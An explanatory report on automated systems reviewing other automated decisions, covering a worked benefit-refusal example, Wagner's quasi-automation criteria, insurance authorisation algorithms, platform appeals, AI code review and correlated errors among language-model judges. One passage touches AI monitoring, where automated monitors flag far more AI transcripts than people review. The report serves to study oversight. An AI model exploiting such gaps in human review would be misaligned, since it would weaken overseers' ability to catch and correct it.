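# Automated Systems That Review Other Automated Decisions, and Whether Human Intervention Can Be Made Meaningful

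## What does it mean for automated systems to review one another's decisions?

Organisations use software to decide many matters that affect people, such as whether a benefit claim succeeds or an online account stays open. When software produces the outcome and no human judges the case, the outcome is an automated decision, and the person it affects is the decision subject. Some organisations also use recursive automation, in which automated systems review, override or hear appeals against the decisions of other automated systems.

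The usual safeguard against a bad automated decision is human intervention, in which a person examines the decision before or after it takes effect and can change it. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among the many political bodies that have endorsed a right to have humans review important decisions made by AI. Under recursive automation, that person may see the case only after several systems have processed it, when there may be little left to decide.

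### A refused claim, step by step

In an invented case, Ruta earns 1,100 euros a month and applies to a benefits agency for help with her rent. The benefit is open to people who earn less than 1,500 euros a month. Her employer pays her March wages late, together with her April wages, so 2,200 euros reach her account in April. Ruta still qualifies, because the agency's rules count wages in the month a person earned them.

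The agency's scoring system takes the April income figure from a payment record and estimates a 92% chance that the claim fails the income test. The agency has set the software to refuse any claim above 80%, so it refuses this one. Before the letter goes out, a second system checks the score. It runs a different model from a different supplier, but it takes the income figure from the same payment record. It estimates a 90% chance and allows the refusal.

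Ruta appeals, explaining that the April payment included her March wages. She attaches the payslip, which lists the two amounts on separate lines. A third system, which handles appeals, files her letter under "disputes income figure" and extracts from the payslip the fields that the agency specified when it bought the software. Those fields include total pay but not the period in which the person earned it. The total matches the payment record, so the system drafts a rejection saying that the new evidence confirms the income the agency relied on.

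Agency policy requires a person to confirm every rejected appeal. A caseworker would have had an hour to spend on the file if the two scores had differed widely. Because they were close, it goes to a clerk who must clear 400 files in a seven-hour day, or about one a minute. The clerk's screen shows that the claim was refused, the check was passed, and the appeal was found to have no merit. It doesn't show the payslip, which is stored in a separate archive. The clerk can click "Confirm" to close the file or "Change" to open a form, which requires an explanation to a supervisor. The clerk confirms, and the agency truthfully tells Ruta in its next letter that an officer has reviewed her case.

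All four examinations of the claim amounted to comparing 2,200 with 1,500. No person or system checked which month Ruta earned the money, which was the only point in dispute.

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The agency is the controller, the organisation legally responsible for the decision system and the personal data it uses. The clerk is a reviewer, a human who examines an automated decision, while the checking software and appeals software are automated reviewers. Escalation means passing a case from an automated system to a human. If the clerk had pressed "Change", that would have been an override, which replaces a system's output with a different decision. The scoring and checking systems both failed on Ruta's claim. If they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, they have correlated errors.

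The clerk had only the machine's output in view, so the mistake was not automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The agency does offer an appeal, but its system has little contestability, which requires that people affected by a decision can both dispute the outcome and have it changed.

### Five ways to set one system over another

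The checking software in Ruta's case is a check in series, meaning that a refusal has to pass the scoring system and then the checker before it takes effect. Such a check can hold a decision back or let it through but cannot replace it with another, so the controller still has to decide what happens to the cases it stops.

Now suppose the agency also let the checker turn a grant into a refusal whenever its own score was above the threshold. This would be an automatic override. The scoring system's reasons on file would no longer explain the outcome, so an appeal that responded to them would not address why the person was refused.

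Routing determines which cases a human sees, and often for how long, without deciding the outcome. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes how Facebook's content moderation did this at the time. Software ranked posts for human attention by the number of complaints, their subject and apparent urgency, whether the press had picked up the case, and whether the complaint came from a privileged source such as a judge. Anecdotal reports suggested that, except in urgent matters such as self-harm, dozens of users had to complain before staff looked at a post. The moderator then had a few seconds for each item, and another algorithm checked the moderator's decisions for validity and consistency.

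Routing is easy to overlook because no one receives a letter about it. In Ruta's case, it caused much of the harm. The agency treated agreement between its two systems as a sign that the case was easy, so the error they shared also deprived her of the hour in which a caseworker might have found it.

In an automated appeal, the decision subject starts the review and can supply material that the earlier systems never had. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) used Australian administrative law as a model for appeals against algorithms and listed questions for designers, including whether a human or an algorithm should carry out an internal review and whether an algorithmic review would just produce the same decision again. It will if the controller reruns the same deterministic model on the same data. An automated appeal can be useful only if it receives new material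 or applies a different test. Ruta did supply new material, but the extraction step discarded the part that mattered.

The idea of a machine hearing the appeal was still marginal a few years ago. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions that companies, academics and civil society groups had made to the Australian government in 2019 on its proposed AI ethics framework, and only a couple considered contesting a decision within the AI system itself or through another one. Legal theory reached the possibility soon afterwards. The phrase "recursive automation" appears in an article by the Italian legal scholar Claudio Sarra, *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (2020), for the case in which a fully automated procedure settles a dispute over an automated decision. Sarra pointed out that the ruling on the dispute is itself an automated decision,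 open to dispute in its turn, and that the resulting chain might stop only when the decision subject expressly asked for a human. (Whether the law permits such a chain is a separate question, and Sarra had doubts.)

The agency controls every system in Ruta's chain, but a reviewing system can also be external to the organisation whose decisions it checks. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on contestable systems, includes the proposal that controllers should run their decisions through a second automated system of this kind. When the two systems disagree, the case goes to a human or to an automated dispute procedure. The comparison can run continuously, or only when the controller's staff or a decision subject requests it, and it leaves a record of all decisions that outsiders can inspect.

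An ombudsman's system that calculated monthly earnings from payslips would have put Ruta's income at 1,100, a different figure from the agency's. But a system with a different owner may still use the same evidence. If the ombudsman's system had relied on the same payment record, it would have returned 2,200 like the others. And if an automated procedure settles the disagreement, the chain of review is longer but still includes no human.

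### The two jobs of human intervention

One purpose of review is to correct errors. Alfrink and colleagues describe human review of this kind as quality control, in which people use tacit knowledge, intuition and access to context to catch the machine's mistakes. For example, anyone who has worked in a payroll office would probably recognise a wage that doubles for one month and then drops back.

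The other job is to give the person affected by a decision a hearing, as administrative law has long done. According to Lyons and colleagues, good practice in the Australian system is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let them respond, and afterwards the person can request a statement of the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasons. They also describe a case from Houston, where a school district used a statistical method called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and in a number of cases to dismiss them. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that the district had violated their right to due process, an argument that did not depend on showing that any particular score was wrong. The private company behind EVAAS treated its source code and methodology as trade secrets, so the teachers lacked the information to challenge their dismissals.

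A review can therefore correct a decision without hearing the person affected, or the reverse. Sarra holds that a qualified person who checks the system again and confirms or changes its decision, without any real exchange with the person affected, has intervened but has not dealt with the dispute. An outside challenger might have reversed Ruta's refusal without anyone hearing her, while a clerk with no "Change" button could have phoned her and listened to her whole story but been unable to correct the decision.

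A chain of systems puts both jobs, correction and hearing, at risk. Correction depends on the reviewer knowing something that the machine did not use, but each system in the chain tends to replace evidence with a verdict. Ruta's file contained almost nothing but verdicts when it reached the clerk. Their agreement looked like strong confirmation, though they all rested on one figure. The hearing fails earlier in the chain. Ruta presented her side in a letter with a document attached, but software turned the letter into a category and a number before any person read it, so the clerk could not have replied to her argument.

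More accurate software may well help correct mistakes, but it is much less clear that it helps give people a hearing, at least for anyone who thinks a hearing requires a person who listens and can be persuaded.

### The human at the end of the chain

The worry that a human reviewer at the end of an automated process may protect no one dates back to at least 2019, when two authors raised it on different grounds.

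Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, asked what could make the right to human intervention in data protection law fail in practice. People may lack the information they need to use the right, and the intervention may introduce its own biases and limitations. According to Alfrink and colleagues, Almada argued that having a human at the end of the chain may not be a sufficient safeguard if that person lacks the authority or ability to decide on more information than the system supplied. Ruta's clerk had the authority, at least on paper, but had no practical way to learn anything that the three systems had not already put on the screen. Removing the "Change" button would have made the situation worse in principle, but it would not have changed Ruta's outcome.

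Almada concluded that controllers must build in ways to contest a decision at each stage of a system's life, an approach he called contestability by design. He also wanted them to compare how human-controlled and fully automated procedures perform, since a human can make outcomes worse. Some organisations that wrote to the Australian government had similar reservations about human review. Lyons and colleagues found submissions that listed fatigue, complacency, bias and sheer volume among its problems, and National Australia Bank warned that results might not be reproducible once a human remade the decision.

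Reviewers may also have reason not to use the authority they have on paper. Sarra described a final reviewer placed over a system that usually outperforms people. The reviewer can either confirm the system's decision or change it and then explain to the organisation why such a reliable system was wrong this time. Sarra expected the reviewer always to confirm, and so to become a mere messenger for the machine. This argument rests on incentives rather than an experiment, but the form behind the clerk's "Change" button creates the same incentive.

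Wagner, who approached the problem through liability, used the term quasi-automation for a process that includes a human only to approve what the machine produced. He thought organisations employed such people partly because some tasks were still hard to automate, but also because legal rules on automated decisions often apply only where no human takes part, and because a human can take the blame. His example was the border officer who searches passengers picked out by an algorithm. The officer may ignore the algorithm in theory, but Wagner thought an officer was very unlikely to do so. Yet the officer was personally liable for mistakes, while the software's developers were not.

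Wagner proposed seven criteria for telling quasi-automation from real human agency:

1. Time: the less time the operator has for the task, the more likely it is that the process is quasi-automated.
2. Qualification: the same holds the less qualified the operator is for the specific task.
3. Liability: the more legal liability the operator bears if the system fails, the more likely it is that the organisation put a human there to absorb it.
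4. Support: psychological and other help with demanding or disturbing work counts against quasi-automation.
5. Adaptation: a process is more quasi-automated the more the operator must adapt to the system, when the system should serve the operator.
6. Information: the operator must have access to everything relevant to a correct decision.
7. Agency: the operator should have the authority to change the decision and should actually do so regularly. An operator who almost never disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency.

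The time criterion makes sense only relative to the task. Wagner cites research on partly self-driving cars in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so two seconds' warning is too short for a driver to intervene. European border guards had an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller was legitimate, according to a 2014 estimate. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Wagner described processes in which somebody looks over the result for three to five seconds. Ruta's clerk had a minute, which is longer than any of these times but was still too short to fetch a payslip from another archive.

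Wagner offered the criteria as pointers, without thresholds or weights. Heavy liability is a warning sign only when it comes with little control; he argued elsewhere in the same article that people with more agency should accept more liability. A low rate of disagreement is a reason to look further, but it cannot show on its own whether the review is meaningful. If an agency's systems wrongly reject one appeal in 200, a perfect reviewer with the clerk's workload of 400 files a day would change two, and a powerless reviewer might change about as many.

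Later lists overlap heavily with Wagner's. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) recommends looking at a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Wagner does not list independence separately, but it matters in a chain, where the clerk may have to justify each decision to overrule the software to the manager who bought it. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a European Union report, adds that the system's decisions should be explainable and that the operator should have "fitting intentions".

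Some definitions of human intervention include these conditions. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), for example, requires a mediator with the competence and authority to change the output. It seems clearer to ask separately whether a human intervened and whether the intervention was meaningful. In Ruta's case, the clerk intervened, because he or she examined an automated decision and had the power to change it. The intervention was not meaningful, because a meaningful one can change the outcome on the merits of the case, and the information needed to judge those merits was in the archive. In practice, people might therefore need a right to human review even where a human made the final decision with an AI system's help. Lyons and colleagues report that two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wrote to the Australian government in favour of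 such a right.

Wagner's criteria mostly describe one operator facing one system. The information criterion is harder to apply to several systems in a row, because someone has to find out what each earlier stage discarded. Ruta's clerk had every output from the three systems, but the line about March had disappeared during extraction, and nothing on the screen indicated that it had existed.

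## Where do automated systems already review or override one another?

Ruta's agency is fictional, but parts of its chain are in daily use. American health insurers let software approve treatments and send doubtful requests to clinicians. Online platforms remove posts automatically and then handle millions of complaints. At some software companies, one AI system writes code and another reviews it.

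### Health insurance: software approves, people refuse

In the United States, insurers often have to approve a treatment in advance before they will pay for it, a step called prior authorisation. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, describes insurers' tools that check whether a patient meets the requirements and then generate recommendations and letters. Insurers also use AI to assess whether a patient already in care still needs it.

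These tools approve the requests they class as simple and low-risk and leave the rest for a clinician, so they determine which patients risk a denial. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have said the same, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. In that article, Stacie Sutter, who works for the medical billing company Ensemble Health Partners, agreed that the insurers' statement was technically true.

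Suppose two patients need the same scan for the same reason. One doctor records an earlier failed treatment in the field that the software reads, and the other mentions it in a note. The software approves the first request at once. The second goes to a clinician, who will probably approve it but might not. Only a person can refuse anyone here, yet the first patient faced no risk of refusal and the second did. The insurers and Sutter can therefore both be right. (Sutter's employer works for the hospitals and doctors who send in these requests, so she has a side in the dispute, but the argument doesn't depend on her word once the routing works this way.)

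Doctors usually can't see the sorting rule, which insurers often treat as proprietary and may change. Sutter said this leaves them to either spend time adding clinical detail that may not help, or send the standard documents and accept a higher risk of delay or denial. Many doctors now use AI themselves. TechTarget reports that generative models now draft submissions and handle multi-stage appeals, and Stateline's *AI vs. AI* describes businesses and nonprofits that offer patients similar help with denied claims and medical bills.

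Software already handles both sides of some radiology authorisations. Ensemble and a national insurer run what they call touchless authorisation, in which nobody on either side handles the request and an answer comes back within an hour. Sutter put its success rate at 92%, without defining success. Disputes could also be automated. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, an article by campaigners against insurers' use of AI, UnitedHealth subsidiaries have filed patents on technology to write authorisation requests, decide them, appeal against the denials and review the appeals. Software would then review other software's decisions from request to appeal, but a patent filing is not evidence that anyone has deployed the technology.

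### What becomes of the refusals

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 organisations that run Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are the private alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. In June 2024, the insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, often after a hospital stay. Patients and their providers appealed against 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

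For every 1,000 requests, that makes 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. The other 98 or so denials stood unchallenged. The 95% reversal rate doesn't necessarily apply to them, because people presumably appeal more often when they expect to win, and an appeal can bring in documents the first reviewer never had. Still, the inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they medically needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

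The 95% is also unusually high. In a companion report, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. Across all kinds of care, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million determinations in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

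All these figures cover denials in general, whether or not software was involved. They can show that appeals often overturn first-stage decisions, but not how much of the fault lies with an algorithm.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

According to the inspector general, the contractor naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processed half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

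NaviHealth also built nH Predict, the subject of the best-known lawsuit in this field. The tool estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he needed no more, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and a second family sued in November 2023. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota summarised their allegation that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the insurance agreements.

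The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed. If so, the company had to reverse fewer than two denials in every thousand, and nobody knows the error rate for the rest. News stories often report the 90% figure as the tool's error rate.

UnitedHealth gives the industry's general defence. Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for its Optum division said the tool guides staff, families and care providers on what help a patient may need and plays no part in coverage decisions. But according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth's own documents show that in 2023 it wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than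 five hours. Staff under such a rule, like Wagner's border officer, would have been free to ignore the algorithm only in theory.

No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the families' requests for evidence, in whole or in part, in six of seven categories, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The material includes information on how the company built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool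 to replace doctors.

The families claim that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for their insurance. By August they had objected, in a filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence to that claim. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. In a similar suit against Cigna, the plaintiffs asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to certify a class of 3 million people, as Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

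### WISeR, Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, used to require prior authorisation for few services. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 kinds of service that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain.

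Private technology companies review the Medicare prior authorisation requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, and that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. A doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A doctor can also skip prior authorisation, but the claim then goes through a medical review before Medicare pays it. The usual right to appeal against a denied claim remains.

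Medicare pays the companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that Medicare's actuary had warned that the companies, which could keep up to 25% of the savings from a denial, had an incentive to deny as many claims as possible. CMS says it counters this incentive by auditing the companies' decisions, paying nothing for denials that patients or doctors overturn on appeal, and making the companies bear the cost of every resubmission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that a poor quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5% to 10%.

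Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post reporting that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, and that the figure rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved initially, or 58%. It is unclear whether they were correcting software or other clinicians. If software alone had held those requests back, physicians overruled it more often than not. But CMS says that a clinician reviews every denial, so some of these physicians may have been overruling a colleague, perhaps with better paperwork.

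Cohere Health, the company that handles requests in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Sutter called this claim technically true. But with a first-time approval rate of 62%, more than a third of patients still had to wait for someone to review their requests again.

Results elsewhere varied widely. EFF found that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS shortly before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. Whether a patient got an injection could therefore depend on which company covered the state and whether its software worked yet. When CMS took formal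 action against Virtix, it was over slow responses, not the accuracy of its AI, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). The records also include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, when the limit was 72 hours.

The pilot has reduced how often people receive these services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, in a study summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

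Use of a service can fall without any denials, because some patients and doctors give up before anyone refuses them. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who lives two and a half hours from his clinic. He made an extra trip for his injection because of the new rules. When the clinic asked him to come in once more to fill out a form about his pain, he didn't go. Appeal figures don't include decisions like his. In the summer, Senate Republicans voted down an attempt to end the pilot, and CMS plans to add services to it, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

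### Online platforms: removal first, review on request

An online platform can let software remove a post or suspend an account without a person approving the decision first. Any review comes afterwards, if the user asks for one. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets users complain to the platform for free and then appeal to an independent dispute body. The Act does not allow platforms to decide the complaints by software alone.

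Since users gained the right to challenge moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, they have challenged 165 million, and the platforms have reversed 30% of those, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so in nearly every case the platform wrote the rule, applied it and handled any initial complaint.

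The share that platforms reverse seems to be higher in the latest reports. For the second half of 2025, the blogger Kieran Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures that the largest services had filed and found that they had reversed, fully or partly, 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The average hides wide differences:

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
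| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without giving their outcomes, so the average leaves them out.

A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, it may be less willing to admit them, or its users may complain more readily about removals that were justified. YouTube accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that the services imposed for manifestly unfounded complaints. That could mean that it receives many unfounded complaints or that it is quick to label complaints unfounded.

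Neither the Commission's headline figures nor Maynard's totals show how many of the original decisions were automated or how many complaints a person examined. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that platforms must disclose their use of automated moderation tools under a common template. But a reversal rate alone doesn't show how many automated decisions were corrected by another machine and how many by a moderator, and that breakdown is the most important missing figure for judging a chain of automated reviewers.

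Outside dispute bodies provide a partial check, since the platforms don't run them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. In the second half of 2025, users brought 14,989 disputes to such bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision went against the platform. For the first half of 2025, the Commission found that 52% of closed cases on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok did. The two figures cover different services and may count cases differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that platforms got worse. Both come from users persistent enough to complain twice, who probably had stronger cases than most.

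### Software: a measured shift from human to automated review

This section includes code review, which makes no decisions about people, because researchers have measured how much of it shifted from people to machines. The insurance and platform figures do not include that measurement.

At most software companies, programmers change the product by submitting a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague normally checks before it is added to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an anonymised company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, obtained the company's code history and AI-use logs, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from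 January 2024 to April 2026.

To estimate how AI affected output, the researchers measured the change in each developer's monthly total after he or she started using the tools, and compared it with the change for colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Bots had written about 38% of the review entries, so the researchers separated these from human reviews by account names, email addresses and repetitive behaviour, and settled borderline cases by hand. They counted a human review as substantive if it included a written comment and as a silent approval if it didn't. The review results are only trends over time at one company, so they can't prove that AI adoption caused the shift, although the timing is consistent with that explanation.

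The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If about 90% had an AI author and 84% had an AI reviewer, at least 74% had both.

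People reviewed more pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025 because the total had tripled, even though the share they reviewed had fallen from about 89% to 68%. The number merged or dropped without a human review grew about ninefold. Human reviews also became less thorough. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals held steady at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many others without comment.

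Substantive human reviews did not get faster either. The slowest tenth of changes that received one took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays fell because the company sent fewer changes through the human review queue and, late in the period, began approving some automatically.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse. They miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often.

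This company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so the size of the shift may not be typical, though the direction probably is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes that used AI, and to 46% on the others. Automated review doesn't seem to have eased the work of the remaining human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The ratio of automated to human review can become far more extreme. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports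 that at the AI company Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people review about 50.

### Where the person stands

In all three fields there is more to review than people can read, and software largely determines what reaches them. The fields differ in which outcomes a person is supposed to review. An insurer's clinician is supposed to review a refusal before it is issued, while approvals can go through without human review. A platform's moderator may review a removal only after it happens, and only if the user complains. At the software company, both approvals and rejections could happen without human review.

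The incentives also differ. A WISeR company earns money by preventing spending, so its mistakes may lean towards refusal. The software company had promised to complete more changes, so its mistakes were more likely to lean towards approval. An organisation that adds a second automated reviewer will probably buy and tune it with the same goal in mind.

Mistakes also come to light in different ways. Bad code can crash, and anyone who runs the program may notice, even if a reviewer missed it. A wrongful removal or refusal usually depends on the person affected to expose it. In the inspector general's sample of nursing facility requests, 82% of refusals were not appealed.

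## Does a second automated reviewer make decisions safer?

A second system can catch a mistake only if it does not make the same mistake. Ruta's checker missed the error because it read the same April figure as the scoring system. The value of a second automated reviewer therefore depends heavily on how often the two systems are wrong about the same people, and neither system's accuracy figure shows that.

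### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two systems answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim meets the rules. The chance that both are wrong on a given case is:

P(both wrong) = e² + r·e(1−e)

Here e is the error rate, the share of cases each system gets wrong, which the formula assumes is the same for both. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 when one system's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same cases. The first term, e², is the chance that both are wrong if their errors are independent, just as the chance of rolling two sixes is 1/6 times 1/6. The second term is the extra risk from correlation, equal to r times its maximum of e(1−e). At that maximum, the total chance of a double mistake is e.

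Suppose two systems each judge the same 100,000 yes-or-no cases, each is wrong on 5% of them, and a controller sends every disagreement to a human. When both systems are wrong, they give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one is wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or 250. Each system also makes 4,750 errors that the other does not, so people receive 9,500 cases. If r is 0.5, the formula gives a shared error rate of 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625. In that case, 2,625 shared errors never reach a person, and people receive only 4,750 cases.

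| Error correlation (r) | Cases sent to a human | Shared errors that pass | Errors among cases where the systems agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 250 | 1 in 362 |
| 0.5 | 4,750 | 2,625 | 1 in 36 |
| 1 | 0 | 5,000 | 1 in 20 |

More than ten times as many errors get through in the second row as in the first, even though the systems agree about 95% of the time instead of about 90%. A manager who looked only at the number of escalated cases would prefer the second row, because the human queue is half as long.

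The manager can't tell from the disagreement rate which situation the agency is in. Two independent systems that were each wrong on only 2.4% of cases would also disagree about 4,750 times, but would share only about 59 errors. To tell the pairs apart, someone has to check a sample of the cases on which the systems agree. In 1,000 such cases, the correlated pair would have made about 28 errors and the independent pair probably one or none.

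Even a correlated check is better than no check in this example, since one system alone would leave 5,000 errors. But the example is optimistic in assuming that people decide every escalated case correctly, and that the controller does not respond to the high agreement rate by cutting other safeguards. It also assumes that the second system can only flag cases for human review. If the second system's answer replaces the first's, the controller has swapped one 5% error rate for another, and no human sees the disagreements.

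### How often do current models make the same mistakes?

Much of the recent evidence concerns large language models, the software behind chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

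Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two.

In the same study, researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the firms used the language models, about 20% received none.

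The 60% match rate can't be used as r in the formula, because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r depends on how often they are wrong together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time.

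Kohli converts the correlation, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n−1)r), where n is the number of models. For nine models and r = 0.39, this is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If the models had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the correlation was nearly as high, at 0.33, on an easier task where the majority was right 89% of the time.

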